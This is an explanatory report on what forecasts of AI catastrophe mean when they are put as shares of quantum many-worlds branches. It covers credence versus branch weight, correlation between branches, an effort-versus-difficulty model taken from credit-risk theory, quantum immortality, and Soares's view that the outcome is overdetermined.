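# AI survival across quantum branches and a forecaster's credence in doom

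## Branches, branch weight and three kinds of uncertainty

Writers on the risks of advanced AI often state a forecast as a proportion of timelines, worlds or branches, as in "humanity survives in 20 percent of timelines." This can express a degree of belief, meaning that the writer thinks survival is about 20 percent likely and uses "timelines" loosely for the ways things might go. It can also be a claim about physics. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps dividing into separate histories, all of them real, and on this reading humanity survives in a fifth of them.

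Most public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings catastrophe, belong to the first reading. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton (a pioneer of neural networks), about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy (an AI safety scientist). Hinton told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". People can have different gut feelings about the same world, so these numbers don't measure anything in the world itself.

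The physical reading also appears, mostly on internet forums. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a fictional work that sets out a proposal for safe AI, a character says nobody knows whether most timelines are alive or dead from AI. She adds that if every "AI winter" (a slump in AI research) had really been a mass of timelines dying, the survivors would have no way to tell. The dialogue presents the dead timelines as real places where these events happened.

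A forecaster's credence that humanity will survive can differ from the total weight of the branches in which it does. For example, a forecaster who gives humanity a 20 percent chance may think that it either survives in nearly all branches or dies out in nearly all of them, and be unsure only which.

### What splits

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wavefunction. Measuring the electron's spin along some axis always gives "up" or "down", but before the measurement the wavefunction generally contains both, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude. In the textbook account, the measurement makes the wavefunction collapse at random to one of the two. By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude.

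In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without the collapse. The Schrödinger equation, the deterministic law by which wavefunctions change, then applies to everything at all times, including the measuring device and the physicist who reads it. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, works through what follows for a spin measurement. In simplified notation, with a and b for the two amplitudes:

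(a · up + b · down) × device ready → a · (up, device reads "up") + b · (down, device reads "down")

Both terms on the right-hand side remain. The wavefunction now contains a device that reads "up" and one that reads "down", and once the physicist looks, it also contains two physicists with different memories.

The usual explanation for why neither physicist notices the other is decoherence, which Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, describe as the radical suppression of interference between parts of a system. Light and air scatter off the device in a way that depends on where its pointer stands, so the difference between the two terms spreads into the surroundings. Each term then develops as though the other were absent. In simple models, decoherence takes something like 10⁻²⁰ seconds. It also happens outside laboratories, for example when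 a star explodes, and on the decoherence account branching goes on more or less everywhere and all the time.

A branch is one of these mutually isolated histories. At a given moment, it has a single past and a great many futures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026). We therefore have to count "the later branches" from a specific date, which is the branch point.

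### Why a share of branches means a share of weight

We can't find the fraction of branches in which something happens by counting them, first because there is no definite number to count. A finer or coarser description of the same wavefunction gives a different number of branches, and no finest description exists. Wilson (2012), in *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time*, quotes the philosopher of physics David Wallace on this point.

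Counting branches would also give wrong predictions. Suppose a physicist measures a thousand electrons, each prepared so that the Born rule gives "up" a probability of 0.9. Every possible sequence of results occurs in some branch. Nearly all of these sequences contain about 500 ups, but laboratories find about 900.

What does match the laboratory is branch weight, the square of the size of a branch's amplitude. The weights of all the branches add up to 1, and when a branch splits, its weight passes to its descendants without loss. In the example, nearly all the weight lies on sequences with about 900 ups. Everett saw that the combined weight of the sequences with the wrong statistics shrinks exponentially as the number of measurements grows. It never reaches zero, and Saunders is frank that the odd branches are still there, inhabited by physicists who will wrongly conclude that quantum mechanics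 is false. He calls them unlucky. (Forum writers often call branch weight "measure", after the phrase "measure of existence" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nobody can feel it: a person in a branch of tiny weight sees the same brightness as anyone else.)

The physical quantity behind "20 percent of timelines" is the surviving share, μ, which is the fraction of total branch weight, after a stated branch point, in which humanity survives advanced AI. The claim that humanity survives in *some* branch is far weaker, because even very unlikely things happen in some branch. A branch with a weight of one part in a trillion would make the claim true.

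Physicists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether branch weights should be called probabilities. According to Saunders, everyone who takes Everett seriously agrees that if the world contains chances at all, they are the branch weights. Some of Everett's defenders reply that it contains none, since every result occurs. The physicist David Deutsch, and later Wallace, argued that a rational person who expects to branch must still weigh the outcomes by the Born rule. Critics find that argument circular, and Steeger and Read, two philosophers of physics, call the current landscape of views "rocky". This report needs only the weaker claim, which has wide support among Everettians, that branch weight plays the part of physical probability in prediction and choice.

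### Three ways of not knowing

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Here p stands for a credence in human survival, so 1 − p is the credence in doom. A credence of one half can come from different kinds of ignorance, as three even-money bets will show.

The first bet is that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. (The digit comes from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which uses the claim that it is a 7 as an example.) A computer could find the answer in a moment, but someone without one can do no better than assign a probability of a half. This is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of your beliefs. The definition of pi implies the digit, but a person can accept the definition without having worked out the digit. Ordinary probability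 theory can't represent this uncertainty, because its rules give every provable statement a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (2016) partly solves the problem by describing a reasoner that watches a slow machine print theorems and learns to give high probabilities to provable statements well before the machine proves them.

The second bet is on the color of a card. A friend shuffles a red card and a black one, then seals one of them in an envelope, and you bet on whether it is red. Calculation can't help you, because the answer is a physical fact about what is in the envelope. This is empirical uncertainty, and you could resolve it by looking inside.

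The third bet is on a quantum coin that nobody has tossed yet. The coin is a device that reports heads or tails from a spin measurement, with equal weights. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, thought that ordinary coin tosses were probably chancy too, since air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance, but he offered radioactive decay as an example for readers who doubted it. With a true chance device, the credence of one half is what Lewis calls resilient, meaning that the bettor can study the machine and its whole history and still have the same credence when the toss comes.

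Suppose that humanity's survival depends on one of these bets, and take the present moment as the branch point. If it depends on the digit, humanity survives in every later branch or in none, because pi is the same in all of them. The same is true of the envelope, because the card was in it before any of the later branches split off. (Freak quantum events might alter the card in a few branches, but those branches have negligible weight.) If it depends on the quantum coin, humanity survives in branches that hold exactly half the weight and dies in the rest. The credence is one half in all three cases, but the surviving share of the weight is 0 or 1 for the digit and the envelope, and one half for the coin.

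The envelope differs from the digit of pi in one respect. If quantum noise in the friend's hands affected how the cards fell, then among branches that split before the shuffle, some have a red card in the envelope and others a black one. The digit of pi is the same in every branch, wherever we place the branch point. With a quantum coin, the kind of uncertainty changes over time. After the coin lands but before anyone looks, each branch contains a definite result that its inhabitants don't yet know, so they are uncertain about the coin in the same way as they are about the envelope.

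*Quantum immortality*, an essay about surviving AI doom, describes a thought experiment that combines two of these kinds of uncertainty. A man guesses the tenth digit of pi, which he doesn't know, and goes to sleep. Seven coins then fall, and quantum uncertainty affects how they land. He wakes only if his guess was right or all seven coins came up heads. If he guessed right, he wakes in every branch that follows from the moment he falls asleep. If he guessed wrong and the coins are fair, he wakes in branches with 1/128 of the weight, less than 1 percent. His credence that he will wake should therefore be 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/128, or about 10.7 percent. This is an average of the two possible shares, weighted by his credence in each, and it equals neither of them. In general, a credence in survival is an average over the possible surviving shares.

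### The same distinction in AI forecasts

Alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, is equally difficult in every branch that starts today. Much of that difficulty is presumably mathematical, since it depends on what a given learning method will produce from given data, which doesn't vary between branches. Other parts depend on physical facts that are already in place. If the problem is hopeless or trivial, the outcome will be the same in every branch, but if it is only fairly hard, researchers might solve it in time in some branches and too late in others.

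Uncertainty about whether an existing model already has hidden goals partly resembles uncertainty about the envelope, because the model is a file of numbers on a disk and all later branches inherit the file. But a good part of the developers' uncertainty is logical, since they can read every number in the file and still not know what the model would do with real power. According to *Logical Induction*, people in practice usually face a mix of uncertainty about how the world is and uncertainty about what that implies. For both kinds of uncertainty about the model, the answer is the same in every branch after today.

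An important decision that nobody has yet made, such as a close vote in a legislature on whether to halt a dangerous training run, is like the quantum coin only if microscopic differences can grow, between the branch point and the vote, into differences in what people do. That is easier to believe of a vote in ten years than of one tomorrow. If enough members have already privately made up their minds, the vote is like the envelope, and its outcome is the same in practically all branches. How much of the path to advanced AI can still vary between branches in this way is an important unsettled question.

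Two forecasters can therefore both say "20 percent of timelines" and mean different things. One thinks alignment is probably too hard for us, with a one-in-five chance of being wrong about that. The other thinks what happens depends on a decision that really could go either way, with a fifth of the branch weight on the good outcome. Only the second has grounds for treating the 20 percent as a physical share of branch weight. Many people who talk about "timelines" or "worlds" mean them only as shorthand for possibilities.

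### If there is only one universe

Many-worlds is a minority view. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of researchers in quantum physics, 15 percent of the more than 1,100 respondents favoured it, against 36 percent for the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, which reprints the report on the survey, adds that only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. Critics of many-worlds object to its account of probability, and some, such as the philosopher Tim Maudlin, doubt that a bare wavefunction could amount to a world of tables and cats.

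The distinction survives without the branches. Lewis drew it for a single universe, between credence and objective chance. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year whatever anyone believes about it. He tied the two together with a rule that he named the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's initial credence, A is some outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. For example, if you are sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent, and nobody has told you the result, your credence in heads should be 0.5. The rule goes from known chances to credences, and it doesn't justify inferring a chance of 0.5 from a credence of 0.5.

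Chance in Lewis's sense is relative to a time, as is a share of branches. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 percent at the start. After some bad turns it is 26 percent at 11:30, and after better ones it is 78 percent at 11:45. At 11:49 the explorer arrives, and the chance is 100 percent from then on. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis writes, and he draws a tree whose trunk is the past and whose limbs are the possible futures. An Everettian could use the same drawing and hold that all the limbs are real. The 42 percent would then be the weight, measured from 11:00, of the branches in which the explorer reaches the centre by noon.

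The translation is straightforward for anyone who believes in random collapse, since collapse theories give each outcome a chance equal, or very nearly equal, to the weight an Everettian gives its branches. "Surviving share after today" becomes "chance of survival as of today". The digit of pi and the card in the envelope have a chance of 0 or 1, and the coin has a chance of one half. The translation is harder for Bohmian mechanics, which 7 percent of the respondents preferred. In that theory, particles always have definite positions, which determine in advance how every measurement will turn out. The result of a quantum coin toss is therefore already fixed, like the card in the envelope, but nobody can find it out before the toss.

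## How a credence relates to the share of branches that survive

A credence in human survival is an average over possible surviving shares, like the credence of the man who bet his life on a digit of pi. Someone who knew every fact that the later branches have in common, including how hard alignment is, could in principle calculate the surviving share μ. A real forecaster doesn't know these facts, so she has to spread her credence over the values that μ might take. If she were sure that μ was 0.3, then by Lewis's principle her credence in survival should be 0.3. Since she isn't sure of any value, she multiplies each one by her credence in it and adds up the results:

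p = C(μ = m₁) × m₁ + C(μ = m₂) × m₂ + …

Statisticians call this sum the expected value of μ and write p = E[μ].

The forecaster will have successors in many branches, so an Everettian may ask which branch her credence is about. It helps to imagine drawing one branch at random, with chances equal to the branches' weights. Then p is her credence that the drawn branch survives. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, accepts this picture for practical purposes but insists that no such draw takes place.

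Very different beliefs about μ can have the same average. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara all put human survival at 50 percent. Anna thinks survival depends entirely on a vote that could go either way, with half the branch weight on each side, so she is certain that μ is 0.5. Ben has no idea how the settled facts and the later accidents combine, and he considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. Clara thinks alignment is either so easy that practically every branch will manage it or so hard that none will, and she gives each a 50 percent chance, so for her μ is either 0 or 1. Anna therefore gives a probability of 0 to humanity surviving in less than a tenth of the branch weight, while Ben gives 10 percent and Clara 50 percent.

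### Measuring how far branches share their fate

The three differ in the variance of μ, which is the average squared distance between μ and its mean. It is 0 for Anna, 1/12 for Ben and 1/4 for Clara. Clara's is the largest that a 50 percent forecast allows. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so E[μ²] can't exceed E[μ], which is p. The variance equals E[μ²] − p², so it can't exceed p − p², or p(1 − p), and it reaches that limit only if μ is always 0 or 1. Dividing the variance by its limit gives a number that runs from 0 to 1 whatever the forecast:

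ρ = Var(μ) / (p(1 − p))

Anna's ρ is 0, Ben's is 1/3 and Clara's is 1.

This number is also the correlation between the fates of two branches, each drawn at random by weight. If the surviving share is μ, both survive with probability μ², so the forecaster's credence that both survive is E[μ²]. If she thought their fates unrelated, it would be p². The difference, E[μ²] − p², is the covariance of the two fates and equals Var(μ). Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, derive the same result for bank loans, with a borrower's default in place of a branch's survival. The correlation is 0 when the probability of default can take only one value, and 1 when it can only be 0 or 1. The HKUST lecture notes *Mixture models for modeling default correction* compare a correlation of 1 to the passengers on an aeroplane, who all die together in a crash.

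If the forecaster somehow learned that one branch had survived, her credence that another had survived should rise from p to E[μ²]/p, which works out as

p + ρ(1 − p)

The news moves her forecast a fraction ρ of the way to certainty. News that a branch had died would lower her credence to p(1 − ρ).

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about μ | certainly 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
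| Credence in survival, p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Credence that a second branch survives, if one survives | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Credence that a second branch survives, if one dies | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The correlation can't be negative, because variances are never negative. So a forecaster never has reason to think that survival in one randomly drawn branch makes survival in another less likely.

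p and ρ don't fully determine what a forecaster believes about μ. Suppose one forecaster gives a credence of 2/3 to μ = 0.5 and 1/6 each to μ = 0 and μ = 1, while another is sure that μ is either 0.21 or 0.79 and thinks the two equally likely. Both have the same p and ρ as Ben, but the first has a credence of 1/6 that humanity dies out in every branch, and the second rules that out. To make her view clear, a forecaster should also say how likely she thinks it is that μ is close to 0 or to 1.

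### Effort against an unknown difficulty

Few people could say what their own ρ is. A simple model illustrates what it might depend on, but its numbers aren't estimates.

Suppose that humanity survives in a branch if its effort exceeds the difficulty of the problem. Effort means everything helpful that can differ between branches, such as how early researchers start, which ideas they happen to try first, and how long governments hold back dangerous systems. It follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation s, which measures how much effort actually varies across branches. Difficulty is a single number T, the same in every branch. The forecaster doesn't know T, and her credence about it follows another bell curve with the same mean m but standard deviation d, which measures her uncertainty.

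For a given difficulty, the surviving share is the part of the effort curve that lies above T:

μ = Φ((m − T) / s)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulty equals the average effort, half the branch weight survives. If the difficulty is one s above the average effort, 16 percent survives, and if it is two s above, about 2 percent survives. Since both curves have the same centre, effort is as likely to exceed the difficulty as to fall short of it, so p is 0.5 whatever the two spreads are.

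The spreads do affect what the forecaster should believe about μ. If d is much smaller than s, she knows roughly how hard the problem is, and μ is probably close to one half, as Anna thinks. If d equals s, μ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is because her credence about the difficulty then has the same shape as the effort curve. The difficulty is therefore like the effort of one more randomly drawn branch, which is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. So Ben, who said he had no idea, holds the same view of μ as someone whose uncertainty about the difficulty exactly matches the variation in effort.

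When d is larger than s, the probability density of μ is highest near 0 and 1. The probability that μ is below some level q is Φ((s/d) × Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The correlation is (2/π) × arcsin(d²/(s² + d²)).

| Ignorance of difficulty, d | ρ | μ below 0.1 | μ from 0.1 to 0.9 | μ above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third of s | 0.06 | under 0.1% | over 99% | under 0.1% |
| equal to s | 0.33 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
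| three times s | 0.71 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| ten times s | 0.91 | 45% | 10% | 45% |

A forecaster can come close to Clara's view without thinking that anything is fated. In the third row, effort matters in every branch, and some branches succeed where others fail. But the forecaster's uncertainty about the difficulty is three times as large as the typical difference that effort makes, so she should assign a probability of two thirds to a surviving share below 10% or above 90%. Even in the last row, she should assign a probability of one tenth to a share between those values.

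For a forecast other than 50 percent, the expected difficulty must differ from the average effort. Suppose the forecaster expects the difficulty to exceed the average effort by enough to bring p down to 0.2, and d is again three times s. She should then assign a probability of about 68 percent to a surviving share below a tenth and about 9 percent to one above nine tenths. "Humanity survives in 20 percent of timelines" would be a poor summary of her view, because a share near 20 percent is one of the less likely outcomes.

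The model leaves out the possibility that people may try harder when a problem looks hard. If effort rises with difficulty in every branch, the gap between effort and difficulty varies less with T, which lowers ρ, as a smaller d would. But d also has to cover every unknown that the branches share, including some about effort. For example, nobody knows exactly how competent today's AI companies and regulators are, and all later branches start from that same level of competence.

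Banks use nearly the same model for loans. In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002), a company defaults if its assets end up worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on a factor common to all companies, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the company's own luck. The common factor corresponds to difficulty, and the company's luck corresponds to effort. The correlation between two companies' asset values corresponds to d²/(s² + d²). Vasicek found that the distribution of the share of companies that default has a single peak when this correlation is below ½ and is U-shaped when it is above ½.

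Bankers care about this because a shared factor makes very bad years much more likely. In one of Vasicek's examples, each loan has a 1 percent chance of default and the asset correlation is 0.4. If the defaults were independent, about 1 percent of a very large portfolio would default every time. With the correlation, there is one chance in a thousand that more than 31 percent will default. Making more loans helps only up to a point. In the HKUST notes, the part of the variance that comes from individual luck shrinks towards zero as the number of loans grows, but Var(μ) remains. For the same reason, having many quantum branches doesn't protect against a difficulty they all share.

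The two problems differ in the data available. Frey and McNeil fit their models to records of defaults, and a bank can see how many of its borrowers defaulted in each of many years. A forecaster sees only one branch and can't check what happened in the others, though reruns of AI training may provide some indirect evidence about ρ.

### Where the counting starts

Both spreads depend on the branch point. If we choose an earlier one, more of the facts that now look settled could still have come out differently, so those facts count toward s instead of d.

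Wei Dai, a forum writer known for his work on decision theory, calls a danger that rests on a fact common to all branches a "logical risk" and one that strikes only some branches a "physical risk". He doesn't regard the two as equally bad. This report uses the broader terms "shared risk", which also includes dangers that rest on a physical fact already in place, and "independent risk". An asteroid, an example Wei Dai discussed with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, can be a shared risk or an independent one.

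Suppose astronomers discover a large asteroid that may hit the Earth in five years. They put the chance at one half, but only because they have measured its path imprecisely. The asteroid is already on a definite course, and five years is too short for quantum differences to shift it by the width of a planet. Counting from today, it therefore hits in practically all branches or misses in practically all, and ρ is close to 1. If we count from a hundred million years ago, tiny differences have had time to grow through many close encounters and collisions. Some branches then have an asteroid on this course and most don't, so the risk is independent and ρ is close to 0.

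The astronomers' 50 percent doesn't apply to those older branches. Hardly any of them contain this asteroid at this moment, so it hits only a minute share of them. The rule p = E[μ] works only if the credence is based on evidence available at the branch point. Someone who counts branches from 1950 therefore has to set aside what humanity has learned since then about how its own branch turned out. Similarly, the 42 percent in Lewis's labyrinth is the chance at 11:00, before the bad turns that follow.

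The same shift happens in the effort model. Suppose a forecaster today has s² = 1 and d² = 9, which gives a ρ of 0.71. Of the 9 units in d², 4 come from facts about today's institutions and methods that are already in place but that she can't judge, and 5 come from the mathematics of the problem. At an earlier branch point, before those institutions and methods took shape, the 4 units would count as differences between branches. Because squared spreads add, s² and d² would then both be 5, and ρ would fall to 0.33. An even earlier start would make s larger still, just as an asteroid risk that branches share today becomes independent between them if we start early enough. The 5 mathematical units would stay in d however far back we went, as would uncertainty about whether a digit of pi is odd.

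How quickly s grows after the branch point depends on physics and society. *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election*, a forum post, argues that someone who knew everything about the present but not how quantum events would turn out could not forecast a US presidential election four years ahead with more than 99.9 percent confidence, because chaotic systems quickly amplify quantum randomness until many facts about the world are different. That is plausible, but it only requires the less likely outcome to have at least 0.1 percent of the branch weight. If one candidate were going to win in 99.8 percent of the branch weight and we had no idea which, quantum randomness would affect the election by this standard, and ρ would still be 0.99. The post's argument is stronger for longer periods. Its example is a rerun of the twentieth century with a famous figure born as a girl, which could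 plausibly have happened and, according to the post, would lead to a vastly different history.

### What survivors could infer

A correlation between branches also affects what people should conclude from their own survival. Suppose the man from *Quantum immortality*, whose case James Miller devised and Alexey Turchin analysed, has just woken. Either he guessed his digit of pi correctly or all seven coins came up heads. How likely is it that his guess was right?

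Imagine 1,280 men who go through this, each with a different digit of pi to guess. About 128 guess correctly, and all of them wake. Of the 1,152 who guess wrong, the coins save about 9. That makes 137 men awake in the morning, of whom 128 guessed correctly, or 93.4 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.934

According to Mallah, many-worlds doesn't change this calculation. In his example, Bob knows that a spin measurement came out "up", but he doesn't know which of two settings the apparatus had. One setting puts 90 percent of the weight on "up" and the other puts 10 percent. Bob should favour the first setting, because if everyone in the experiment guesses the setting that favours the result they saw, most of them, by weight, will be right whichever setting was used. The waking man can reason the same way about his guess.

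Believers in quantum immortality have trouble accepting this. They hold that a person should expect to live through any danger, since he survives in some branch and can't experience the branches in which he is dead. The man in the experiment would then be certain in the evening that he would wake. He also knows that when he wakes, he will be 93 percent sure of his guess. But if he is certain what he will reasonably believe tomorrow, he should believe it now. He could then learn digits of pi by guessing them and arranging to be killed if he was wrong. Miller and Turchin consider this conclusion absurd, though they don't entirely rule it out.

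The problem doesn't arise on the ordinary view, because the man isn't certain he will wake. In the evening he has a 10.7 percent chance of waking, and if he wakes he will be 93.4 percent sure of his guess. Multiplying 0.107 by 0.934 gives about 0.1, his original credence in the guess.

A believer who wants to keep his certainty can reject the update instead. *Quantum immortality* sets out the argument as follows. The man's guess is wrong with probability 0.9. He is certain to wake if he guessed right, and equally certain to wake if he guessed wrong, because he is bound to find himself in the branch where the coins all landed heads. Waking therefore tells him nothing about his guess, and in the morning he should still think it 90 percent likely that he guessed wrong and that the coins saved him. Turchin calls this the path-dependent view because it follows one person from evening to morning,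 whereas the calculation that gives 93 percent compares everyone awake at the end.

Mallah objects that deaths in some branches add nothing to the others. He asks us to imagine a universe so large that copies of the same man play Russian roulette with ordinary revolvers on many planets, and the losers bleed for several minutes before they die. During those minutes there are clearly two groups, the wounded and the unharmed, and the unharmed gain nothing when the wounded die. A quicker death would leave the unharmed in the same state, and he argues that it makes no difference whether the copies are in quantum branches or on distant planets. If the guess was wrong, the branches in which the man wakes therefore have 1/128 of the weight both before and after the coins fall, but the path-dependent argument works only if that fraction counts as 1.

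The philosopher David Papineau makes a similar complaint, which he calls "premature renormalisation". A survivor is certain the next morning that he survived, and the believer wrongly adopts this certainty the night before. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that many-worlds contains only branch weights, so there is no objective chance of survival for the believer to get wrong. People can use these weights to work out what will happen or in which futures they should expect to find themselves, and branches without them are irrelevant to the second question. The paper also offers an argument that would help the man who refuses to update, although its own concern is whether survival is evidence for many-worlds. When I see a spin come out "up", I learn something, because I might have been the one who saw "down". But nobody observes the branch in which he died instantly. Unless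 there is some hidden fact about who I am, beyond my memories and psychology, "I am the survivor" then means only "the survivor is the survivor", and I learn nothing from it.

That is a serious argument, but it has an awkward result if a nurse checks on the man in the morning and finds him alive. She could have found him dead, so on any view she has learned something, and she should be 93 percent sure that he guessed correctly. The man knows everything she knows. If he still puts the probability at 10 percent, the two of them can bet on the digit, and over many such mornings he will lose heavily.

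Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, defends the nurse's side with a similar pair. Jack lives on Earth, where a volcanic eruption could have ended all life long ago, and Jill watches from Mars. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But if both know the whole history, Jack's only extra information is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on how common eruptions are. People should believe what their evidence supports, even if they couldn't have had different evidence. Thomas also explains why survivors often seem to be a biased sample. If a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence about the diet's effects. They would be much stronger evidence if he had picked the people when they were young and all of them had reached 100. The man in the experiment resembles the people picked young, because he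 was in it before anyone knew whether he would live. The ordinary update therefore seems right to both methodical bettors and outside observers, and the believer can avoid it only by giving the man's own survival a special status that the nurse has no reason to grant.

Miller and Turchin designed the case with AI in mind. A pessimist might think there is a 10 percent chance that he is wrong about the danger and humanity survives in every branch, and that otherwise humanity has only a 1 in 128 chance of surviving. If he finds himself alive afterwards, he should be 93 percent sure that he was wrong. A believer in quantum immortality who refused to update would be 90 percent confident that he had survived by luck. The two would then disagree about whether to build the next system. If it posed the same danger and survival depended on a new, independent chance event, the first would put the chance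 of surviving again at about 93 percent and the second, if he cared about all the branches, at about 11 percent.

The effort model gives less dramatic results, which depend on how much of the uncertainty the branches share. With d equal to s, the probability that the problem was easier than the forecaster's middle estimate rises from 50 percent before the outcome to 75 percent after survival. With d three times s, it rises to 90 percent. On average, low difficulty and high effort contribute to the survivors' margin of success in the ratio d² to s², so with d three times s, an easier problem than expected accounts for nine tenths of the margin. If ρ were 0, survivors would learn nothing about the difficulty from surviving, because they would have known it beforehand.

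This assumes that survivors know only that they survived. Real survivors would also know how they survived, and a record of near-disasters that people caught at the last minute could outweigh the update from survival alone. No one can yet make the inference for dangers that humanity hasn't faced. Being alive today is evidence that existing AI systems weren't lethal, but it is evidence about more powerful systems only to the extent that they resemble existing ones.

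The pessimist can still use the 93 percent in some of his plans today without believing in any kind of immortality. *Quantum immortality* gives the example of a long-term investment, which is worth something to him only if humanity survives. He should choose it mainly for how it would do in worlds where he is wrong about AI, perhaps because the technology stalls in several important areas, even though he thinks those worlds unlikely.

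## The view that the outcome is already settled in nearly all branches

Nate Soares is a prominent defender of Clara's kind of forecast, in which humanity survives in nearly all branches or nearly none. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under one of his posts on decision theory, a reader suggested that the branches where humanity succeeds at alignment should have roughly as much weight as those where it fails. Soares answered that thinking "there's a 20% chance we make it" isn't the same as thinking that we make it in 20 percent of the branches starting from here. He guessed that "whether we win or lose from the current board position is grossly overdetermined". The post was online by 25 October 2022, when Noosphere89 (2022) linked to it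 in *Logical Decision Theories*. Matolcsi (2024) quotes and disputes the comment in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

An outcome is overdetermined when its causes are more than enough to produce it, so removing one of them wouldn't change the outcome. In a chess game where one of two strong players is a queen ahead, a spectator who can't see which player is ahead may put White's chances at 50 percent. But if the players finished the game a thousand times from that position, the same side would win nearly every time.

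### From a shared difficulty to a tiny share

The problem is equally hard in all later branches, but if it were moderately hard, some would solve it and others would not. Soares's argument therefore also requires our civilisation to be far from the borderline, either well short of what the problem demands or comfortably above it.

Part of that distance is social. We don't know how readily the public would respond to arguments about AI, or how sensibly governments would act if opinion shifted, but both could be fairly stable features of the present world that a change in the weather wouldn't alter.

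If a civilisation is far short of the mark, one stroke of luck won't save it. Suppose a researcher happens to have the right idea. Her colleagues still have to take it seriously, the leading company has to adopt it, and that company's rivals have to hold back until the work is done. If each of these accidents has an even chance of happening, independently of the others, then each one halves the surviving share:

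μ = (1/2)ⁿ

With 10 necessary accidents, μ is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent. With 30, it is less than one in a billion. (Soares's own illustration used 75.) In the effort model, these correspond to difficulties about 3.1 and 6 standard deviations above the average effort, so roughly doubling the gap shrinks the surviving share about a millionfold.

Soares suggests, as a rough rule, that luck would have to supply about as many bits as it takes to specify a safe AI to people who know what we know. Each even-odds accident supplies one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. If 30 well-chosen answers would lead today's researchers to a solution, random disturbances should produce the equivalent of those answers in about a billionth of the branch weight. This is more an analogy than a derivation, since nobody knows how many answers would be needed. Persuading governments to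 stop building dangerous systems might also take far fewer bits than explaining how to make them safe.

The halving depends on every accident being necessary, independent of the others and at most 50 percent likely. Thirty accidents with a 90 percent chance each would leave about 4 percent of the weight. There may also be many routes to safety. If any of 1,000 different sets of 30 accidents would suffice, at 50 percent per accident, the surviving share could be up to 1,000 times larger, but still only about one in a million. The argument could therefore hold even if many routes had been overlooked. A lack of independence is a bigger problem for it, because one early accident, such as a different person taking charge of a leading company, could lead to a dozen of the others.

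Soares says that whether the outcome is already settled depends on the branch point. If the branches start when people can already hear self-replicating factories coming towards them, hardly any contain survivors. Fifty years back, quantum events could still affect who would be born, and he thinks a few dozen well-placed accidents would very likely have been enough to save Earth. The points of no return lie somewhere in between, and he doesn't know whether they come weeks, months or years before the end. For branches starting from the present, he thinks saving a doomed Earth would probably take a great many accidents, but he admits he hasn't worked through the question in detail.

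In the effort model, "nearly all branches" can be a strong claim. If a forecaster puts survival at 50 percent and her uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment is three times the spread of effort across branches, she should be only 30 percent confident that the share of branches in which we survive is below 0.1 percent or above 99.9 percent. If her uncertainty is ten times the spread, she should be 76 percent confident, and it has to be about 25 times the spread for her to be 90 percent confident. Someone who calls the outcome grossly overdetermined therefore has to believe that the differences between branches are tiny compared with our uncertainty about what they have in common, which doesn't follow merely from not knowing how hard alignment is.

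### The program that always returns 62

A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate has taken place, gave an example of branches that differ but share the same outcome. A program takes ten minutes to run, and the correct answer is 63. In that time the computer and its user split into a vast number of branches, yet the user can count on seeing 63. If the programmer has made a mistake and the program returns 62, it will do so on every run and in every branch that descends from the start of the calculation, because the bug was already there when the calculation began.

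Exceptions can occur when a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory or quantum noise affects the order in which parallel parts of a program finish. But engineers log such errors, replace unreliable machines and harden the ones they send into space. The commenter thought that humanity's fate might resemble the wrong answer. A process already under way might reliably kill us or reliably save us, and we might be unsure which only because we aren't clever enough to work it out.

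The example shows that constant branching doesn't by itself make outcomes differ between branches. It is weaker evidence about how AI turns out, because engineers design computers so that microscopic differences don't affect the result, and nobody designed companies and governments that way.

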